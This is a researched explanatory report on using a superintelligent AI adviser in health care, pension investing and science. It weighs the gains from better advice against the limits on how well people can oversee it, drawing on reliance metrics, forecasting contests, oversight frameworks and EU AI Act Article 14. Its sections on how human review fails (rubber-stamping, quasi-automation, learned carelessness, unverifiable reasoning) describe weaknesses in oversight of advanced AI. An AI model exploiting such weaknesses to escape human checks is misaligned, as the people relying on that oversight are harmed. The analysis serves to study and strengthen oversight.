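# Decision support from superintelligent AI in health care, finance and science: possible gains and the oversight required

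## What a superintelligent adviser is and what it means to oversee one

In decision support, an AI system supplies a prediction, a recommendation or an argument to help a person or institution make a decision. Simple forms are already common. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) describes existing AI advisers such as clinical software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis and "robo-advisors" that automate financial planning. A superintelligent adviser would do this kind of work far better than any of the people it advises, and on almost any subject.

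Mucci and Stryker (2023), writing for the technology company IBM, expect people to use superintelligence "to make the best possible decisions" in health care, finance, scientific research and every other industry. In their account, people still make the decisions. But someone who relies on advice they cannot judge has handed over more of the decision to the AI than the word "support" suggests.

### What the adviser supplies

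A prediction is an estimate of how likely something is. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, describes a program that estimates a patient's risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The surgeon and patient still have to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

A recommendation settles more for the user than a prediction does. It names one option or ranks several, as when software gives a doctor a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The ranking depends not only on the risks but also on how length of life is weighed against quality of life. The reviewer (the person who must accept, reject or change the recommendation) therefore has to check that weighing as well as the forecast. Even a prediction alone involves choices. The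 European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), points out that decision-support systems typically select the relevant data and draw inferences from them before the user sees any output.

An adviser that offers arguments leaves the most for the reviewer to decide. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposed a form of this called "evaluative AI". The doctor picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the system sets out the evidence for and against it. The system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but it need not recommend any, and the doctor controls which ones to explore. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) set out a research programme to build this on formal models of argument, with several AI systems debating the hypotheses.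 It has not yet led to a tested product.

### Who acts

Giving advice is one of four ways to divide the work between an AI system and people. The table applies them to a pension fund that might sell shares and buy bonds.

| Division of labour | What happens at the pension fund |
|---|---|
| The AI advises | The system proposes the trade. The trustees decide, and their staff place the order. |
| The AI acts after human approval | The system prepares the order and sends it once a person approves. |
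| The AI acts and a human can stop it | The system trades by itself. A person watches and can halt it. |
| The AI acts alone | The system trades by itself, and nobody follows the single trades. |

Engineers have long used scales of this kind. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. The levels in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) are close to the four in the table, ranging from pure assistance to a human "out of the loop". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, named after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

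Feng and colleagues' main point is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Superintelligence therefore doesn't by itself require giving a system more autonomy. AI systems built only to answer questions stay in the table's top row however capable they become, and a hospital could own the best diagnostic system in the world and still allow it only to advise.

A system that is only meant to advise can still end up making the decisions in practice. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, deployed an algorithm that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation. Some scholars call this "quasi-automation", because a person signs off on the decision but the result is the same as if the machine had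 acted alone. The EDPS therefore advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it operated autonomously. Giving a person the final decision does not by itself ensure oversight. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer can detect a bad recommendation and has the power, time and motive to stop it.

### Superintelligence and superhuman skill

The usual definition of a superintelligence, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including science, general wisdom and social skills. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain at many tasks. The scientific community cannot hold a conversation, for example.

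*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does, as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The difference matters for oversight. An adviser that only just met Bostrom's definition would outthink any one doctor or trustee, but a large institution might still reconstruct its reasoning by putting enough specialists on it. Even an entire research field could not reconstruct the reasoning of an adviser that met the DeepMind definition.

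Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because it could wrongly suggest that humans have no role left. Even when humans cannot improve the system's thinking, they are still needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile. For example, a reviewer who could not improve a treatment plan might still be the only one entitled to decide what the treatment is for.

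Both definitions exclude systems that are superhuman at only one task, such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Bostrom has used the phrase "domain-specific" superintelligence for such systems, and companies have adopted the looser usage. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) presented a Microsoft system that had diagnosed difficult published cases more accurately than the doctors it was compared with. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI chief, Suleyman (2025), then predicted "medical superintelligence" within a few years, and described it as expert-level performance across the full range of diagnostics together with highly capable planning and prediction. This standard is much lower than Bostrom's, since an expert-level system need not exceed the best experts even in medicine.

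Suleyman argues that narrow systems are easier to contain and to align with human interests. This is plausible, because a program that only diagnoses has fewer ways to do harm than one that can do anything. But narrowness is less help to a doctor who has to review the program's diagnoses. If the program is far better than the doctor at diagnosis, its lack of other abilities does little to make the review easier.

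In December 2026 no system is superintelligent across the board. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)", and recent results support both parts of this description. In October 2026 an OpenAI system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture about how much computing time certain logic problems require. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Genewein and colleagues list an AI system's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. AI also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. These results are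 all in mathematics or software. Evidence about superintelligent advice has to come from systems that beat experts at particular tasks, and conclusions about an adviser that beats them at everything are extrapolations.

### Three decisions

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends a drug for a patient instead of an operation. The doctor and patient decide together, and the patient's health, perhaps life, is at stake. The result emerges over weeks or years, and only in part, because nobody can see how the same patient would have fared after the operation. Patients can also die after the right treatment and recover after the wrong one, so a single outcome proves little about the advice.

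Under US law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, it enables them to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails this condition, since the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. The agency recommends that developers describe the data and clinical studies behind the software, and that the output flag missing or unexpected inputs. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that clinicians can judge the basis of a recommendation once they see it, which becomes doubtful when the system's reasons go beyond what any clinician knows.

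At a pension fund, the system recommends a change to the holdings, such as selling shares to buy bonds. The trustees decide, but the members' retirement income is at stake, and most members never hear of the trade. It can take years to tell whether the change was a good one, even though new prices come in every day, because chance moves prices so much that a good change can lose money over that time and a bad one can make money.

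Theorems and drug candidates are both scientific claims, but they differ sharply in who judges them, what is at risk and how long checking takes. Mathematicians decide whether to accept a theorem, and they mainly risk the later work they build on it. If the AI system writes out the proof for a proof assistant (software, such as Lean, that mechanically checks every step), they can find out the same day whether the proof is valid. For a drug candidate, a company decides whether to pay for tests, and regulators decide whether to allow trials in humans and later the sale. The company risks its money, trial volunteers risk their safety, and it takes years of experiments and clinical trials to find out whether the claim is true.

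### Reliance and checkability

Researchers who study how people use advice mostly work with one simple arrangement, the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and must decide what to do with it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) contains a review of the measures they use. One is the share of cases in which people drop their own first answer for the adviser's. For numerical estimates there is the weight of advice:

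weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a trustee expects a return of 4 percent, the AI system predicts 8 percent and the trustee settles on 7, the trustee has moved three-quarters of the way toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.75. This weight does not measure whether the move was wise, which depends on whether the advice was right.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance on AI as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. A doctor who accepts every recommendation, or ignores every one, avoids one of these errors but still does not rely on the AI appropriately, because the doctor is not judging which recommendations are correct.

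Both errors occur in experiments, at rates that depend heavily on the circumstances. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with AI help, the teams missed 3.9 percent of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice (under-reliance), and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right (over-reliance). Under-reliance rose to 64.5 percent when one AI system confirmed a team's wrong answer, and over-reliance passed 10 percent when the AI systems agreed with each other on a wrong answer. The study counts over-reliance only where people abandon a correct answer of their own. With a superintelligent adviser, that measure would leave out most of the harm, because the reviewer would seldom have a correct answer to abandon.

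The form of the advice also matters. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports two experiments that compared Miller's evidence-for-and-against approach with ordinary recommendations with explanations. People who received the evidence made more accurate decisions and over-relied less, though they under-relied slightly more. They also relied more on the evidence they were given than on their own background knowledge, so the approach protects them only to the extent that the evidence is sound and complete.

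Whether a reviewer can do better than guess when to trust a recommendation depends on checkability, which is how easily and reliably someone who could not have produced the recommendation can test it. A problem can be hard to solve even when its answer is easy to check. For example, finding two large prime numbers that multiply to a given 300-digit number may be beyond any reviewer, but anyone with a computer can multiply two proposed numbers and see whether they fit. A formal proof is similarly easy to check, but the reviewer has no quick test for the pension fund's trade or the patient's treatment and has to think the problem through again.

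Checking an adviser's answers against one's own works well enough when both are equally reliable. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each choose between two treatments, one of which is right, and their errors are independent. The doctor chooses correctly 80 percent of the time. If the system does too, either is equally likely to be wrong when they disagree, so a disagreement is a good reason to look again. If the system is instead right 98 percent of the time, the two disagree over about 21 patients in 100, and the doctor is wrong in more than nine out of ten of those disagreements. At 99.9 percent, the system is wrong in about one disagreement in 250.

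The EDPS observes that human operators often feel too unqualified to challenge a system's output, or fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that later proves correct. Training doctors to be more confident would not help in the example, because deference is the best policy for a doctor whose only check is a second opinion of their own. But a doctor who always defers will give the wrong treatment to the 2 patients in 100 for whom the system is wrong. The better the adviser becomes, the less a reviewer can learn by repeating its work, and the more oversight depends on tests that do not require the reviewer to match its ability.

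## How much better advice is worth and what limits the gain

A doctor who defers to a far better adviser accepts a few wrong treatments in exchange for many more right ones. How good a bargain that is depends on how much the advice improves the decision. Decision theorists measure this as the difference between two expected values (averages over everything that could happen, weighted by probability):

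gain from advice = expected value of the best choice made with the advice − expected value of the best choice made without it

The gain from advice cannot fall below zero for someone who knows how reliable the advice is and uses it well, because they can always ignore it. Someone who trusts bad advice too much can end up worse off.

### A worked example

Suppose a patient has an illness with probability 0.3. Treatment adds 10 units of health if the patient is ill and, through side effects, removes 4 if the patient is healthy. Not treating counts as zero. A doctor with no further information should treat, but the expected gain is only 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 units.

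An AI adviser with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity flags 90 percent of ill patients and clears 90 percent of healthy ones. If the doctor treats only the patients it flags, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 4 = 2.42. A perfect adviser would raise it to 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Value of the best choice | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|
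| No adviser | 0.20 | – |
| 90 percent | 2.42 | 2.22 |
| 99 percent | 2.94 | 2.74 |
| 100 percent | 3.00 | 2.80 |

The 90 percent adviser provides 79 percent of the gain from a perfect one. Going from 90 to 99 percent adds 0.52, and further improvement can add at most 0.06. A hospital with these patients should care more about getting a good system soon than about waiting for a superintelligent one.

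The pattern reverses when a mistake does much more harm. If treating a healthy patient loses 40 instead of 4, the doctor without advice should treat nobody, and the 90 percent adviser is worth nothing because, among the patients it flags, the expected harm to the healthy ones slightly outweighs the benefit to the ill. The adviser is worth consulting only if its accuracy exceeds about 90.3 percent, and at 99 percent it is worth 2.69. The threshold also rises when the illness is rare. With the original gains and losses, it is about 99.75 percent if only one patient in 1,000 is ill.

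Near-perfect accuracy also matters when many steps must all be right. An argument with 50 independent steps, each 90 percent likely to be correct, is entirely correct about once in 200 times. At 99.9 percent per step, it is entirely correct 95 percent of the time. In some kinds of trading, the best forecaster takes most of the profit, so a tiny lead in accuracy can be worth more than all the earlier improvements.

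The example also gives the doctor only two options. No diagnosis can raise the value above 3.0 while the treatment stays the same. If the adviser found a drug that gained 30 for the ill instead of 10, the maximum value would rise to 9.0. The most ambitious predictions about AI mainly concern this kind of gain.

### What the optimists expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He predicts it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He guesses this would bring reliable treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

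Amodei is less sure about economics. He finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match the roughly 10 percent annual growth that several East Asian economies achieved in the late twentieth century. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is 20 percent annual growth, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. But he doesn't think governments will or should hand their economic policy over to AI, so in that scenario the AI would be an adviser.

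Suleyman wants what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which would work on particular problems, within limits, and always in the service of people. His main example is medicine, where he stresses making world-class clinical knowledge and treatment available everywhere. He also predicts cheap and abundant renewable energy before 2040, with AI playing a big part.

Much of the medical gain that Suleyman describes requires no new discoveries. In the worked example, a clinic without a specialist moves from 0.2 to 2.42 as soon as it gets a system as good as a specialist. Amodei's predictions, however, depend on new treatments, and therefore on AI that can do things no specialist can.

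### Four premises and their objections

Better advice will bring large gains only if people now decide badly, a shortage of intelligence is the reason, they will follow the better advice, and they can carry it out. A serious failure of any one of these conditions limits the gain, even if the others hold.

Some decisions leave room for improvement. Amodei points out that biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of its difficult test cases, while doctors solved at most about 20 percent. Those cases are far harder than a doctor's usual work, so the results overstate how much ordinary patients would gain.

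Other decisions turn out badly through chance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error" and that people already perform close to the limit this sets. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

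Amodei accepts that such limits exist. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so a huge increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little. If errors double every day, for example, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days. He and his critics disagree about how many valuable decisions are limited in this way. In the worked example, a limit of 95 percent on anyone's accuracy would lower the ceiling only slightly, from 3.0 to 2.71, but a limit of 55 percent would leave almost nothing to gain.

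Amodei gives most attention to whether intelligence is the bottleneck. He borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and more intelligence likewise achieves little when something else is in short supply. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but lack the data to choose between them, so he doubts that superintelligence would help them much, except perhaps by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator. The limits he lists are missing data, chaos, the slow pace of the physical world, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

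He still expects high returns in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress in the field comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and most do not depend on one another, so AI could pursue a large number at once. He therefore guesses that AI could increase the rate of discovery at least tenfold. The evidence supports the claim that AI would speed up discovery better than it supports the tenfold figure, because it comes from discoveries that succeeded. It gives little indication of how often equally clever people failed because an experiment was too slow or the data did not exist.

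The time experiments take limits how much better advice can speed up research. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, four for thinking and six for experiments and trials. An adviser that did all the thinking instantly would cut this to six years, making the process 1.7 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would also require shorter experiments. Amodei expects some shortening, because AI could design laboratory models that better predict human responses, and because a drug with a large effect needs a smaller trial than one that barely works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that experiments on people and organisations have drawbacks for society, and that societies probably will not, and should not, allow a rapid increase in them. Their point is strongest for economic policy, because nobody can test thousands of central bank policies on the same country at once, the way robots can test thousands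 of cell cultures.

Amodei has also been criticized for expecting too little. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that he seems to assume, without giving an argument, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. His essay partly answers this. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on the rest of science will be limited because other factors will run short first. This answer is reasonable for drug development but much weaker for mathematics, where AI has solved famous problems without waiting for experiments.

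The next assumption is that people follow the advice. In the worked example, the doctor would treat everyone without an adviser, so nothing changes when the system flags a patient as ill. The whole gain comes from the 66 patients in 100 whom the system clears and the doctor would otherwise have treated. A doctor who accepts the advice only when it confirms the usual practice gets no benefit from it. Under-reliance therefore loses the most benefit when the advice is most surprising, which is also when a sensible reviewer will be most suspicious of it.

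Caution is often justified. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes to make decisions about them, such as predicting insurance risk. They found that most still run on decades-old statistical methods, and they give safety as a major reason. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was partly predicting a diagnosis that had already been made. The formula depends on accuracy in use, which a hospital may need a long trial to measure. Amodei worries more about people who reject AI altogether, especially those with the most to gain, though he expects most of them to accept it eventually.

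Finally, someone has to be able to carry out the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and organised workers. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. The speed probably depends on the decision. Pension trustees already take advice and could switch to a better adviser at their next meeting. A health ministry that receives an excellent plan for reorganising its hospitals would first have to make changes much like those the factory owners made.

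Much investment advice, unlike good medical advice, loses its value when everyone has it. A pension fund profits from a forecast only if the market does not already share it. Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News (*Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts. He also expects AI systems to dominate the betting sites where ordinary people now trade on future events.

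### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting contests can test whether skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a series of them since 2024. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems gave probabilities for the same 99 questions, on subjects from elections to company results. The events had not happened yet, so the answers could not have been in any system's training data, and the systems could not see the professionals' forecasts.

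*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's scores against the professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

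In about a year, the professionals' lead over the AI systems shrank from large to undetectable. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as big as the summer one would appear 93.5 percent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Results from other contests also suggest that the gap has closed. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, though the humans who enter are not necessarily the world's best. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the system. Robert de Neufville, who has worked with Preseen, once wrote that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. A year later,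 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thinks they are close.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI with "superforecasters", people with exceptional records in earlier contests. Several AI systems now perform at a level statistically indistinguishable from theirs. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems kept improving while the human benchmark stayed fixed. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, where the human and AI teams forecast at the same time.

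*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examines ForecastBench, which shows entrants a recent probability from a prediction market or forecasting platform on half of its questions. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that market figure, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market figure and 68.1 with it. Copying the figure would have scored 70.9, and answering "50 percent" every time would have scored 50. Decision-makers without an adviser can already use whatever they can look up for free, so an adviser that does no better than a public market figure adds little. But most decisions, such as how to treat a particular patient, have no such figure.

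These results are so far compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since AI has matched trained humans without clearly outperforming them. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, nevertheless counts that prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. Humans and AI would score equally if randomness in events had stopped both at the same limit, but also if AI were just now overtaking humans. The AI systems have improved so quickly that overtaking is the more likely explanation, though two close seasons are not enough to decide. The best performance so far is also not a reliable guide to the limit. The Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as well as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead.

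The human benchmark may also rise, because people use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses and other research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, improved participants' accuracy by 24 to 28 percent.

Even if AI never forecasts better than the best humans, it is already far cheaper. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Most decisions are made without an expert forecast, and for these, AI forecasts should be compared with having no forecast at all.

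The contests leave out much of what an adviser has to do. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months, while a pension fund plans for decades. Decisions also need conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead if it does not separate cause from correlation. If surgeons mostly operate on fitter patients, a system could correctly forecast that patients who have the operation will live longer, and still be wrong to recommend it over drug treatment.

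## What makes human oversight meaningful

A doctor who knows that surgeons mostly operate on fitter patients could notice when an AI system mistakes this for a benefit of the operation. The patient gains only if the doctor is also free to choose another treatment, is paying attention and wants to get the decision right. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turned requirements like these into a definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call a person's oversight effective if and only if the person has:

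- **causal power**, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- **epistemic access**, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know which action would reduce it;
- **self-control**, the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which takes attention and a clear head;
- **fitting intentions**, a wish to reduce the risk while giving other interests their due weight.

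An overseer needs real power to affect the outcome. Sterz and colleagues call choices that make no difference "pseudo-options", such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that everyone ignores. The overseer's knowledge can be incomplete, as long as it is enough for the job. Self-control can fail through no fault of the overseer. For example, someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day may get so bored that their mind wanders. Lack of time mostly limits the overseer's knowledge, but in extreme cases, when the chance to override lasts a split second, it also limits their power.

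In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) build on this definition but measure oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also split the knowledge condition into three: the right information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A hospital that records warnings without displaying them needs different software, whereas a doctor who sees a warning and mistakes it for a glitch needs training.

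Measuring results can expose failures that checking the four conditions might miss in practice. For example, a conscientious doctor with full authority might override ten correct recommendations for every wrong one. Reviewers would have to measure patient outcomes to find the problem, because the doctor's job would look fine on inspection.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims for oversight, each harder than the one before: taking over when the system fails, catching its individual errors, and achieving better results together than the person or the system could alone. When the system is far better than the person, the person can do little to improve on its results. People can still take over when it fails, as long as they keep the skill to do so.

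### Which condition fails first

In the treatment case, the doctor has the power to prescribe something else, and the patient can refuse. Most doctors want their patients to do well. The doctor's knowledge is the first thing to fall short, because the doctor cannot tell which recommendations are wrong once the system's reasons go beyond the medicine the doctor knows. The doctor may still know things the system doesn't, such as that this patient dreads surgery or tends to forget tablets.

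Attention is likely to fail next, because a reliable system makes few errors for people to catch. A doctor who consults a system on 20 decisions a week will get a wrong answer about every two and a half weeks if it errs in one case in 50, but only about once a year if it errs in one case in 1,000. Sterz and colleagues note that people who work with a reliable system rationally turn to other tasks, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

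The pension trustees would know too little even if their adviser were human, since few trustees can judge a manager's market forecasts. But they can judge whether a trade suits the fund, based on when it has to pay pensions and how large a loss it can bear. Their motive is also weaker than the doctor's. A trustee who rejects the advice and loses money has to explain why, while one who follows it and loses the same amount can blame the adviser. Sterz and colleagues warn of this effect when overseers must file a report each time they override a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to the design of the overseer's job. It suggests that more satisfying work could improve people's intentions, but accepts that designers cannot prevent conflicts of interest.

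A proof assistant supplies most of the knowledge needed to check a theorem. Mathematicians still have to read the formal statement and its definitions to make sure the software verified the theorem they wanted. They can do this carefully for ten theorems but not for ten thousand, so the first limit on their oversight is attention.

Nobody can tell from a molecule alone whether it will work as a drug, so companies have to test it. But a company that has spent years on a drug candidate has a motive to read an unclear result as a success. This is partly why a regulator with no share in the profits decides whether trials can go ahead and whether the drug can be sold.

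### Signatures, explanations, liability and off switches

Organisations can point to any of these as evidence of oversight, but each provides only part of what oversight needs.

Someone with the formal power to refuse a decision can sign it off without reading it. EU data protection law restricts important decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, points out that any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid the restriction, at least by the letter of such laws. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a person who approves everything.

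Explanations give reviewers information, but reviewers have to be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked still raised trust.

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the reviewer reasoning they can change, whereas most explanations only justify a finished decision. Suppose the system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms fit a disease that the drug treats well. If the doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes the drug dangerous, the system recalculates and may withdraw the recommendation. This gives the doctor real influence, but mainly when they know something the system does not, since they will not find the flaw in an argument they cannot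 follow.

Legal liability determines who pays or faces punishment after something goes wrong. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. They therefore equate effective oversight with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The law, however, can hold someone liable who lacked the knowledge or power to prevent the harm. Liability gives that person a motive to be careful but does not help them recognise bad advice.

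Blame can also fall on the wrong people without a lawsuit. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested the wrong man because facial recognition software produced a false match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the people who had used the software, although the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green argues that those who chose to introduce the software were more responsible.

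An off switch matters most for a system that acts by itself. If a system only gives advice, a reviewer can ignore it, but it is hard to know when to do so. Switching it off can also lead to worse decisions. In the earlier example of the doctor and the 98 percent accurate system, doing so would raise the number of wrong treatments from 2 to 20 in every 100.

### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

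Green examined 41 laws, bills and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that requiring such oversight can make matters worse. Most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people are bad at overseeing algorithms, because they follow wrong advice and override correct advice. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges often detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

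If people cannot catch a system's errors, requiring them to do so gives false reassurance. Governments can adopt faulty software on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, then told critics it was only a "second opinion".

The Wisconsin Supreme Court contradicted itself in a similar way when it allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, its accuracy matters, and the judge's discretion is a poor remedy for its errors.

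Green doubts that training or better design could fully solve the difficulty of checking algorithms' predictions. Agencies adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to check the predictions. Green considers checking a prediction harder than making one. The difficulty would be greatest with a superintelligent adviser, except where answers are easy to check, as formal proofs are.

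Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but they warn against dismissing human oversight before establishing what it requires. They point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and to designs that make the task easier. One such design offers a short list of answers with a guaranteed minimum probability of containing the right one. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from such a list were more accurate.

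This reply shows that oversight can work in some settings, which Green does not rule out, but it doesn't answer his complaint about laws that assume oversight works without testing it. The four conditions would help carry out his proposal that agencies should have to show, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. Green was mostly worried about inaccurate or unjust software, so his argument needs one change for a superintelligent adviser. If the adviser is very accurate, the reviewer's signature would mostly hide the fact that nobody can catch its few mistakes.

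### What European and US law require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. "As appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions;
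- stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

Sterz and colleagues find power, knowledge and self-control in this list, but no direct equivalent of fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do more than what they want. They also point out that the list omits the system's inputs, which an overseer may need to understand just as well as its output.

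The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that bought an AI adviser in 2027 might therefore use it for years without Article 14 ever applying.

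Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) places medical devices under Annex I, which would include treatment software that counts as a device. Its examples from Annex III include credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. Article 14 therefore probably doesn't cover the pension fund's adviser, though financial regulators have their own guidance.

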